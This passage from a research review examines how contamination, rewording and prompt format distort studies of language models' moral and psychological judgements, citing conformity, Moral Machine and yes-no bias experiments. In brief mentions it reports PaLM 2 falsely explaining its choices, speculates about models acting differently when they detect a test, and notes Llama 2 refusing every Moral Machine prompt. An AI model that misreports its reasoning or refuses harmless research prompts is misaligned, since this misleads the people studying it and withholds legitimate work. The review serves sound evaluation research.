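The other experiments test three well-known biases. Anchoring is the tendency to estimate a quantity too close to a number seen just before. Its index runs from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the estimate equals the number). Framing is a change in preference when the same options are described as gains or as losses, measured here as the difference between the two descriptions in how often the respondent picks the safe option. The sunk-cost effect is extra willingness to continue a failing project after investing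 in it. The results below are for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with no assigned personality.

| Experiment | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

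When the prompt did not mention Asch, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When it did, the model followed the group in 83.3% of the textbook trials. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the consensus anyway, so it had not misjudged the lines. A researcher who had run only the version that mentioned Asch and used invented content would have found 39.2% conformity, almost exactly the human rate, on material the model had probably never seen. That result would look like an excellent replication, but it would not show how the model behaves when the prompt leaves Asch out.

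Two Llama models from Meta hardly conformed, whether or not the experiment was named, until Bose added a sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. With that sentence and the name of the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with invented content. We would expect this drop if the model remembered the original items or result. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which fits a script better. Two other results make the contrast less clear. The Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols even without a group, so the new task was not equally hard for all the models. And when gpt-oss-120B had no assigned personality, its conformity fell by more than half on invented content.

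The framing results come closest to what a script predicts. The framing effect was near zero without the name. With the name, it was larger on invented stories than on the textbook one about a disease outbreak, which is the opposite of what a model repeating the published figure should have shown. Bose suggests that the model may have learned that framing experiments are supposed to show a difference between gains and losses, and produced that difference more freely when it had no memorised answer to repeat. A model that detected signs of a test might do the same, and the design can't separate the two explanations.

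The anchoring test shows that replacing a question's content can change more than its familiarity. The textbook questions were about facts gpt-oss-120B had already learned, so it answered correctly regardless of the anchor. The counterfactual questions were about invented quantities, so the anchor was the only information available, and using it was arguably sensible. It would be a mistake to read the jump from 0.00 to 0.95 as a bias uncovered by removing contamination, because the model could no longer rely on knowledge to answer. A moral vignette could change in the same way if, for example, the invented version left out what readers ordinarily know about trolleys or hospitals.

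Nothing produced a sunk-cost effect, not even naming it. This is evidence that a label doesn't automatically reproduce the published result, since a model trained on text about Asch was surely trained on text about sunk costs too. One possible reason is that people usually write about sunk costs as a mistake to avoid. Another is that the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the better choice clear.

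PsyAgentBench contains 41,904 trials, but its design limits the conclusions they can support. Only the conformity experiment used more than one model, and each experiment had one scenario type for textbook content and one for invented content. The larger framing effect on invented content could therefore be due to the particular story used. None of the four experiments in the table requires a moral judgement. A fifth, on favouritism between groups, mostly showed when the model refuses.

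The label is also ambiguous, because telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment comes close to asking it to conform. Bose proposes a test, not yet run, that gives the model the Asch task under the name of a different experiment. If the model still conformed, it would probably be responding to the task. If its answers shifted towards the effect associated with the other experiment, it would be following the name. Under either explanation, naming a study in the prompt can create the effect the study is meant to measure.

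### Recognising a paper without matching its results

If models draw on studies they have read, their answers might match people's best on the studies they recognise. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *COGGYM*, using a large collection of experiments on common-sense reasoning. Overall, even the best models matched human answers much less closely than people match each other. To test recognition, the researchers showed models the instructions, examples and questions from 175 experiments, with identifying details removed and no internet access, and asked for the title of the paper. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments (16.6%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five.

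The researchers then scored how similar each recalled title was to the real one, letter by letter, and correlated that score with how well each model's answers fit the human data. The correlations were .11, .12 and .10 for the three models, and none was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues concluded that recognition alone did not seem to affect fit.

*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in econometrics, shows formally that overlap with the training data biases a model's measured accuracy only to the extent that overlap and accuracy are correlated. If half of the studies were in a model's training data but it did no better on them than on the rest, its average score would still be a fair guide to its accuracy on new studies.

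However, with about 175 experiments, a correlation of .11 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −.04 to .25, which rules out a strong association but not a modest one. Naming the title is also a crude measure of what a model has learned about a study. A model that had learned the finding but named a different paper by the same laboratory would count as not having recognised the study. Errors like this push a correlation towards zero.

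Even if the true correlation is zero, the finding is compatible with Bose's. Wu and colleagues told models that they were participants in a cognitive science experiment but did not say which one, so their prompts resemble the unnamed half of PsyAgentBench. In that half, gpt-oss-120B showed no conformity or framing effect, although its training data almost certainly covered both. A model that can recall a study when asked for its title may not use that knowledge when asked for a rating.

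*Machine Spirits* (2026) studied model traders in a simulated asset market. When the researchers showed models the instructions and asked where they came from, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 all identified the original paper and its authors. But when the researchers searched the reasons models gave for their decisions during the experiment, only o3 and, rarely, Gemini 3 Flash used words that suggested they knew the literature. A keyword search can't detect knowledge that a model uses without mentioning it, so this is at best weak evidence that the other models didn't use what they knew.

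The two projects also tested different kinds of result. Someone who has read one paragraph about Asch knows what the participants did. The CogGym experiments collect graded judgements on many separate items, and the measure of fit depends on the average human answer to each. Few articles print those averages in the text, so a model that had memorized the paper could usually reproduce the direction of the main effect and little else.

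Knowledge of a study can also make a model's answers less like people's. Naming the Asch experiment moved gpt-oss-120B from 37 points below the human rate to 46 points above it, so its answers exaggerated the effect. Naming the framing experiment brought its answers closer to people's. If recognition makes answers more human-like on some experiments and less on others, the correlation between recognition and human-like answers could be near zero across a whole collection, even though recognition changed many answers.

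Researchers have also debated the gap between recognition and use in work on simulated societies. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that groups of model agents came to share a convention when pairs were rewarded for choosing the same symbol. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave the experiment's instructions to 14 models and asked what the instructions resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing material about such games from their training data.

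Flint Ashery and colleagues argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model's ability to recognise a game does not show that it uses its knowledge of that game. The models had described a two-player game in which players should stick with their first successful choice. Agents that rigidly followed that advice would have held on to different symbols and prevented the whole group from agreeing, yet the groups did agree. They also point out that the agents can't learn from published research which symbol to choose.

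This last defence does not apply to most moral vignettes, because the literature does specify the expected answer. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally tested models on the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment with a famous result, most models gave published research as the basis for their choices. In this respect, the footbridge dilemma is much closer to the ultimatum game than to the choice of an arbitrary symbol.

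### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to invent new content, which can rule out word-for-word recall. If the effect then drops sharply, as it did in Llama 3.3 70B, there is good reason to distrust the original result. But the model may still be following a script it learned for that kind of problem. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game's symbols would hide its structure, and the same probably applies to a trolley dilemma moved to a silo. New content also doesn't stay new for long, because researchers usually publish their materials. Bose released all the scenarios in PsyAgentBench, so developers may already be training new models on them.

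Another option is to use studies whose results nobody had published when the model was trained. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments from the United States. An earlier version, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of .85 between predicted and actual effects. In the final version, correlations stayed high for studies neither published nor posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. Memorization can't explain those correlations unless the results had leaked in some other way. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which could happen if it had learned what each type of experiment usually shows but not how weak the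 effects tend to be.

Researchers can be more confident that a result was absent from a model's training data if the human data were collected or first released after the training cutoff. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast the results of economics experiments from their published plans, using only papers whose findings first appeared after each model's cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that always predicted the average effect in the other papers.

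Vivalt took several precautions against leaks but accepts that she can't fully exclude prior knowledge of the results. She searched for the first public release of each paper, then for earlier mentions in talks, abstracts, author websites and the press, and finally asked the models to report any results they recalled. Their answers included no results from the 39 papers that had passed the first two checks, but some from papers she had already excluded. The forecasts still beat the benchmark after she removed the papers that the models had predicted best, which are the most likely to have leaked. Cutoff dates are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives May 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and August 2025 as the end of the training data.

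New human data help less when the experiment is old. If psychologists repeated the footbridge study next month, no current model could have read the new ratings, but a model could predict them well from the 2009 ratings. The study itself has to be new, and even then a close match between the model's ratings and people's shows only that the model did not copy the result. GPT-6 Astra forecast effects that nobody had published, so a model can evidently predict people's responses without having read them. It could do the same with an unpublished vignette, and its ratings would then be predictions about people rather than evidence of its own dispositions.

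When the study is already public, researchers can compare models trained before and after its release. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* applies this test to pairs such as Claude 3 Haiku, with a training cutoff in August 2023, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a cutoff in July 2024. If the later model is much more accurate, the study may have been in its training data. But newer models are usually better in other ways too, so this is hard to confirm from the comparison alone.

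The most direct way to check whether a model has read a study is to search its training data, which is possible only if the developer has published it. For other models, researchers have to use indirect tests, and the results can differ widely. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A web search flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated, based on overlapping text and the presence of the correct answer. A test that asked six models to restore a missing word or a missing wrong option flagged 72.5% on average.

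Neither figure is the true rate. A text search misses paraphrases, and the web differs from a model's training data. The second method probably flags too much, since a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Searching the training data would settle which texts were included, but it would still miss a study that the data only paraphrase, and it could not show what the model had learned from the matching texts.

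There may be no particular text from which a model learned a script. Thousands of passages about trolleys, lifeboats and organ transplants could teach it what a moral dilemma is supposed to show, even if none of them quotes the vignette. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the problem is intractable for social simulations unless researchers strictly control the training data. In a vignette study, researchers would have to train one model with such discussions and another without them, then compare their judgements of the silo. If personal force affected both models' judgements equally, the script could not be the reason. But removing every discussion of killing one person to save several would also remove much of what people have written about the ethics of killing, so a difference between the models could reflect missing moral knowledge as well as the missing script.

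## Rewritten vignettes whose meaning changes

Researchers can also change a few words of a published vignette so that its moral meaning is different but almost all the wording stays the same, which is the reverse of a counterfactual version. A model's rating should stay nearly the same if the model relies on familiar sentences, and change if it responds to what the sentences describe. If the model also judges as people do, its rating should change in the same direction as theirs and by about as much.

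### Altered theory-of-mind tasks

An early use of this method was to test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. In one classic task, a bag contains popcorn but has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label, and the participant has to say what she believes is in the bag. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. When Ullman kept the bag opaque but added that Sam couldn't read, the figure was 98%. In another task, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Ullman changed "in" to "on", so that John would see the cat when he came back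 and looked around. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John thought the cat was still on the basket.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones, even though its score is above 99%.

The failures don't show exactly what the model lacked, because the altered tasks require more than reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps. They concluded that models often missed the common-sense fact that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

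Newer models do much better. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new tasks based on seven of Ullman's alterations, since the published ones may have entered training data. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini passed most of them. But every model failed when the object was on a container instead of in it, and only GPT-5 got partial credit when someone moved the object between transparent containers; the others got none. In one of these failures, Claude's reasoning summary described the altered story as a "classic false belief task", and Claude gave the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the difficult alterations require picturing the scene, though they tested each alteration with only two questions.

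Ullman could use common sense to decide which answers were right, but moral vignettes can't be scored that way. Researchers have to ask people to rate the original and rewritten versions and use those ratings as the standard.

### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

Schröder and colleagues applied the method to 30 of the scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at .95 with people's. Some edits changed a single letter, such as "to shame him" to "to shave him" in an item about a man who cut off an elder's beard. The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also gave each item ten times to each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model whose developers had trained it further on about 10 million human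 responses from psychology experiments.

The following pairs show average ratings before and after the edit:

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
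| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | A tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

On the original items, every model correlated with people at .97 or higher. The edits had much less effect on the models than on people:

| | Correlation between original and reworded items | Average shift in points | Correlation with people on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .54 | 2.20 | |
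| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | 0.42 | .53 |
| GPT-3.5 | .89 | 0.75 | .46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .80 | 1.18 | .64 |
| Centaur | .83 | 1.25 | .61 |

The correlation of .99 means that GPT-4o-mini's rating of an original item predicts its rating of the reworded one almost perfectly. The average human rating crossed neutral between the two versions in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

Schröder and colleagues had predicted this from how models learn. Developers train language models on sequences of tokens, so a model is likely to treat similar sequences similarly. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will also treat similar meanings similarly, or that it will distinguish between two sentences that share most of their words but mean different things. The researchers acknowledge that later training rewards answers that human raters prefer, but argue that this training also uses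 text.

The results fit this argument well for GPT-4o-mini and less well for the other models. Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted more than half as far as people's did, and their correlations between original and reworded items did not differ significantly from the human correlation after correction for multiple tests. A further test did find that the relation between original and reworded ratings differed between these models and people. Even GPT-4o-mini's rating moved 2.37 points when rats replaced stray cats, though it hardly moved when "shame" became "shave". Both edits are tiny, so similarity of wording can't explain that difference.

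### The charge that the items were confusing

In their 2026 follow-up, Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the reworded items made little sense. If people are confused by a tree that needs rescuing from a kitten, their average rating is a poor standard for a model. Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 new scenarios, each of which changed an original into a new, coherent situation by altering how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the agent acted on purpose.

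The four models tested, which included GPT-5, correlated with people at .89 to .95 on these rewrites and .97 to .98 on the originals. On average, the models' ratings were 0.08 points further from the human averages on the rewrites than on the originals, which was not a significant difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which were in both studies, correlated with people at .89 and .94 on these rewrites, but at .46 and .53 on the earlier study's rewrites.

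Participants also rated how confusing each scenario was. The average rating was 2.70 for the items that Schröder and colleagues had reworded, 1.58 for the new rewrites, and about 1.45 for each set of originals. People also disagreed more about the earlier rewordings, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 compared with 1.37. Across all the scenarios, models made larger errors on those that people found confusing or disagreed about.

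Dillion and colleagues then estimated how much of the models' difficulty with the earlier items this could explain. For each of the 30 pairs, they calculated how much further the models were from the human average on the reworded item than on the original. This alignment gap averaged 1.08 points. Using a regression, they estimated that the gap would be 0.63 for a pair whose two versions were equally confusing. When they also held human disagreement equal, the gap fell to 0.44 and was no longer significant (p = .18). They concluded that unstable human judgements were probably responsible for much of the poor performance.

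### How much the confusion explains

Schröder and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They told both people and models that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors, so neither had much reason to read "mosquito" as a slip for "neighbour". But even with this warning, it was unclear what situation to imagine when a man stops his wife from leaving Earth.

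Confusion may have inflated the human shift of 2.20 points. In all 30 pairs, the edit moved the human average towards neutral, and sometimes past it. People who can't make sense of a sentence may choose 0 or scatter their answers across the scale, and either would pull the average towards 0. The man who kept his wife on Earth received an average of −0.06, but the standard deviation of 2.47 suggests that participants didn't agree that his act was neutral. Some participants may also have overlooked the edits, since the average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" was positive, at 1.76.

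However, this kind of confusion can't easily move an average well past zero, and in four pairs the human average ended more than a point on the other side. Three of these were the pairs about the prisoners, the rats and the mosquito. In the fourth, a runner who took a shortcut to win a marathon became one who simply ran the course to win. GPT-4o-mini's ratings stayed on the original side of neutral in all four pairs, and it gave the honest runner −3.90, almost the worst possible rating. A campaign to free people who were rightly convicted is also easy to understand.

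The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it appears because, with only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the final estimate runs from −0.21 to 1.08. That range includes both zero and the full original gap, so confusion and disagreement could explain all of the gap or none of it. The interval is wide partly because the regression estimates the gap for a pair whose two versions are equally clear, and few pairs are close to that, since the rewording made most items more confusing.

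Controlling for human disagreement is also questionable. It makes sense to allow for the fact that disagreement makes a sample's average less precise, but people also disagree because a question is hard or touches on a real moral conflict, and a model may do badly on it for the same reason. Dillion and colleagues accept that their analysis can't exclude this. The reworded prisoner item had the widest spread of all 60 items in the original study, with a standard deviation of 2.93. About 187 people rated it, which puts the average within roughly 0.4 points of the true value, while GPT-4o-mini was more than five points away. A regression that adjusts for disagreement would attribute part of this error to the item's spread, even though imprecision in the human average explains almost none of it.

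Neither study shows whether GPT-5 makes the same mistake about the prisoners, because Dillion and colleagues pooled their four models when they analysed the earlier items. They also did not test Llama 3.1 or Centaur, or report how far people's ratings moved between the old and new versions of their own scenarios. If many of the edits changed people's ratings only slightly, a model that ignored those edits would still have correlated well with people. Even so, the contrast in the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini is too large to dismiss. The earlier items probably made models look less sensitive to meaning than they are on ordinary sentences, but GPT-4o-mini did miss some plain changes of meaning.

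### Comparing the changes directly

A better measure is whether the model's rating changes most where people's ratings change most. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured this with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They made up to three edits to each dilemma. One spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with someone close, such as "your family". They tested 22 models and gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people.

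Nearly all the models responded to the edits, usually becoming 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People shifted by similar amounts, most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the text spelled out the consequences (8.3). Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions.

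A model's agreement with people on the unedited dilemmas did not predict well whether its answers changed as theirs did. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict on 65% of the dilemmas, and the correlations between its shifts and people's ranged from .28 to .50 across the three edits. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched only 35% of the verdicts, but its shifts correlated with people's at .52 for consequences and .61 for suffering. With 20 dilemmas, even a correlation of .50 is compatible with anything from about .1 to .8, which is too imprecise to rank the models. Still, the results give no support to the assumption that a model which agrees with people about a vignette will also agree with them about an edited version.

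### Understanding and values

Agreement on coherent rewritten scenarios is good evidence of understanding in one sense. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing those answers the same way. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, a standard test of self-recognition, without recognising itself.

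The high correlations on coherent rewrites support the claim about answers. GPT-5 also predicted how confusing people would find each scenario (a correlation of .81, compared with .31 for GPT-3.5), which would be difficult for a model that only matched new sentences to old ones. Neither result shows that GPT-5 reaches its answers the way people do.

If a model's ratings don't shift as people's do after an edit, the model may have misunderstood the edit, or its values may differ from theirs. GPT-4o-mini could have registered the word "rightfully" and still favoured releasing prisoners, and its disapproval of killing rats could reflect more concern for animals than most people have. Its rating of the honest marathon runner is harder to defend as a difference in values. A comprehension question would help to separate the two explanations. Kosinski's popcorn task included one, about what Sam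 sees when she opens the bag, and GPT-3.5 answered it correctly. Researchers could similarly ask whether the prisoners in the story were guilty, but neither Schröder and colleagues nor Dillion and colleagues asked the models comprehension questions.

When an edit changes a model's answers in the same way as people's, the model's values are no easier to identify, because a model that had only learned to predict human ratings would respond to every edit just as a model that cared about wrongful imprisonment would. This problem is especially clear when the edit brings in "your family". A language model has no family, so if its choice changes, it is probably working out what a person would do.

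Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that numerical ratings don't establish how a model would make actual decisions. A model could rate the release of guilty prisoners exactly as people do and still ignore evidence of guilt when helping a legal charity choose which convictions to challenge.

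## Changes of wording and format that should not matter

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by wording or format that leaves the meaning of the question unchanged. A model's judgment of a dilemma should depend on whether the prisoners being released are guilty or innocent, but not on whether the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" or "Case 1" and "Case 2". Researchers have changed models' answers by relabelling the options, reversing their order, asking for a yes or no, and letting the model reason before it answers. The pattern can also differ between languages. A study that uses only one format may therefore report a moral preference that would reverse in another format.

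### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Each scenario had two possible outcomes, such as driving on and killing three pedestrians or swerving and killing three passengers. The scenarios varied in nine attributes, including the characters' age, gender, number and species. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto wrote such scenarios as text and gave 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4. He asked the models which case was "better for autonomous driving", Case 1 or Case 2.

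Takemoto calculated an average marginal component effect for each attribute. For age, this is the probability that the respondent spares a group when it is young minus the probability when it is old, averaged over everything else that varies. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means age made no difference on average.

Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's, and Takemoto suggested that language models may tend to make more uncompromising decisions. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked why it had saved the smaller group, it often replied, falsely, that its choice would cause fewer deaths. It gave the same reason when the groups were equal in size, so its explanations did not reliably show what had determined its choices.

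Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. A model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences if the scenarios are balanced, so Oh and Demberg checked how the original program had generated them. In scenarios that varied the size of the groups, the larger group belonged to Case 1 about 75% of the time. The program had distributed age, gender, species, fitness and social status just as unevenly. Passengers always belonged to one case and pedestrians to the other.

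### How position can look like a preference

Suppose a model ignores the content of a scenario and picks the first case with probability p. Suppose also that the young group belongs to the first case with probability q, and otherwise to the second. The model can spare the young group in two ways: by picking the first case when the young are there, or the second case when they are there. The probabilities of sparing each group are:

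P(spares the young) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(spares the old) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The apparent preference for the young is the difference between them:

4pq − 2p − 2q + 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If p = .7 and q = .6, this is .4 × .2 = .08, although the model has no preference about age. With 8,000 scenarios, the standard error would be about .01, so a statistical test would indicate a clear preference for the young. Adding scenarios would reduce the standard error but leave the bias unchanged. If the researcher balances the design so that q = .5, the second factor is zero and the false preference disappears, however strongly the model favours one position.

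This formula fits Llama 2's answers with the labels "(A)" and "(B)" well. With those labels, p was close to 0 and q was about .75 for several attributes, which gives an effect of about −.5. The formula fits the original results less well. With the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers, which gives an effect of only .06 × .5 = .03. Any much larger preference must have had another source, such as a position bias that changed with the type of scenario.

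Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time and showed almost no preference on many attributes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B did show several preferences, though many of them differed from those in the original study. For four open models, the researchers also counted how often an answer changed when they altered the prompt:

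| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after relabelling as (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Changed after swapping the contents of the two cases | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Same choice under all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

A model that answered at random would change its answer half the time. Mistral's 78% is worse than chance because the model tended to choose the same label even when that label referred to different people.

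The standard in the bottom row is hard to meet. If Llama 3.1 70B gave its usual answer 88% of the time under each prompt, and its lapses were independent, it would give the same answer under all 16 prompts in only about 13% of scenarios. Its choices were most stable in scenarios that set more lives against fewer, or humans against pets. Models were also accurate across the prompts when one option spared everyone. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. Their results more directly support the narrower conclusion that the earlier study did not measure the models' preferences reliably. The models are also old. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from June 2023, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024.

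Later adaptations of the Moral Machine kept the same prompt. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models and found that some preferences reversed between versions of the same model. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians by .7, and the next version favoured pedestrians by .7. The human preference for pedestrians was .1. If the program still tied passengers to one case and pedestrians to the other, a model would produce this reversal by switching from choosing one case 85% of the time to choosing the other 85% of the time.

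Takemoto (2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from human preferences by about 21%. This may be because larger models have more humanlike priorities. But the largest model in Oh and Demberg's tests was also the least affected by labels and order, so part of the trend could come from weaker position bias. Rerunning the scenarios with the cases reversed would help separate the two explanations.

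The rest of the prompt also affects the answers. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used the Moral Machine's own descriptions instead of Takemoto's. GPT-3.5 now preferred to spare the smaller group, and Llama 2 refused every prompt. The researchers suspected that Takemoto's phrase "better for autonomous driving" had influenced GPT-3.5, but did not test this.

### Saying no and doing nothing

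Yes-or-no questions can bias answers towards one of the two words, and questions about whether to intervene can bias them towards inaction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for both biases in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In their first study, the models and 285 people in the United States responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

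Omission bias is a preference for causing harm by doing nothing over causing equivalent harm by acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a test for this bias in which the same choice was worded in two ways, so that an option required action in one version and inaction in the other. For example, if someone hates a job that helps many people, the question can be whether they quit or whether they stay. In that test, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both versions. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before. A researcher who used only the version where altruism required no action would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

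The second bias appears when a model answers "no" both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" In dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, the wording of such questions changed people's choices by 4.6 percentage points on average. 404 Media reports a range of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

Chatbot training may cause both the omission bias and the yes-no bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version with extra training on human answers. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but other developers train their chatbots differently.

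Omission bias and a bias towards "no" are easy to confuse. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of questions about situations such as an injured deer. In one question, a friend will put the deer down only if asked. In the other, the friend will do so unless someone stops him. Answering "no" to both counts as omission bias, because the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. But "no" means inaction in every question, so a model that favoured the word "no" would get the same score as one that favoured inaction. The average rate was 30% in these scenarios, which the researchers selected because a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed about them, but 17% in a random sample of the original scenarios.

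A bias towards the word "no" is also different from a tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, using several forms of each question. Given a neutral choice between two options, GPT-4o chose the first in 63% of the English cases. It chose that option in 42% when asked whether it agreed with it, by answering "yes", and in 43% when asked whether it disagreed with it, by answering "no".

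The results are a better fit for a tendency to reject the statement than for a bias towards "no", which is Braun's interpretation. If GPT-4o had favoured the word itself, it should have said "no" more than 63% of the time in the last condition. The other four models' English answers show the same pattern. In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent pattern across models and forms of question, so a correction worked out in English may not be valid in another language.

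### Measurements on newer models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects of question wording, answer order and answer labels in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The study collected 1.35 million answers about 20 dilemmas and tested the models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the researcher requested. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. "Yes" came first in half of these questions and second in the rest. Another set used neutral labels such as A and B to distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirmative answers.

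The effects below range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no influence. Negative values in the first three columns mean the model favoured "no" or the option printed second. The last column shows how strongly the model favoured the affirmative answer when the labels were neutral.

| Configuration | Total yes-no effect | Effect of the word | Effect of position | Affirmative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
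| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −.91 | −.70 | −.21 | .04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −.74 | −.40 | −.33 | .03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −.08 | −.03 | −.05 | .42 |

Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" whether the question asked about approving or opposing. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass a check that only reversed the yes-no questions, but it had the strongest tendency of all the models to give the affirmative answer when the labels were neutral. The affirmative answer to an ordinary yes-no question is always the word "yes", so a bias toward affirmative answers and a bias against the word "yes" could cancel out.

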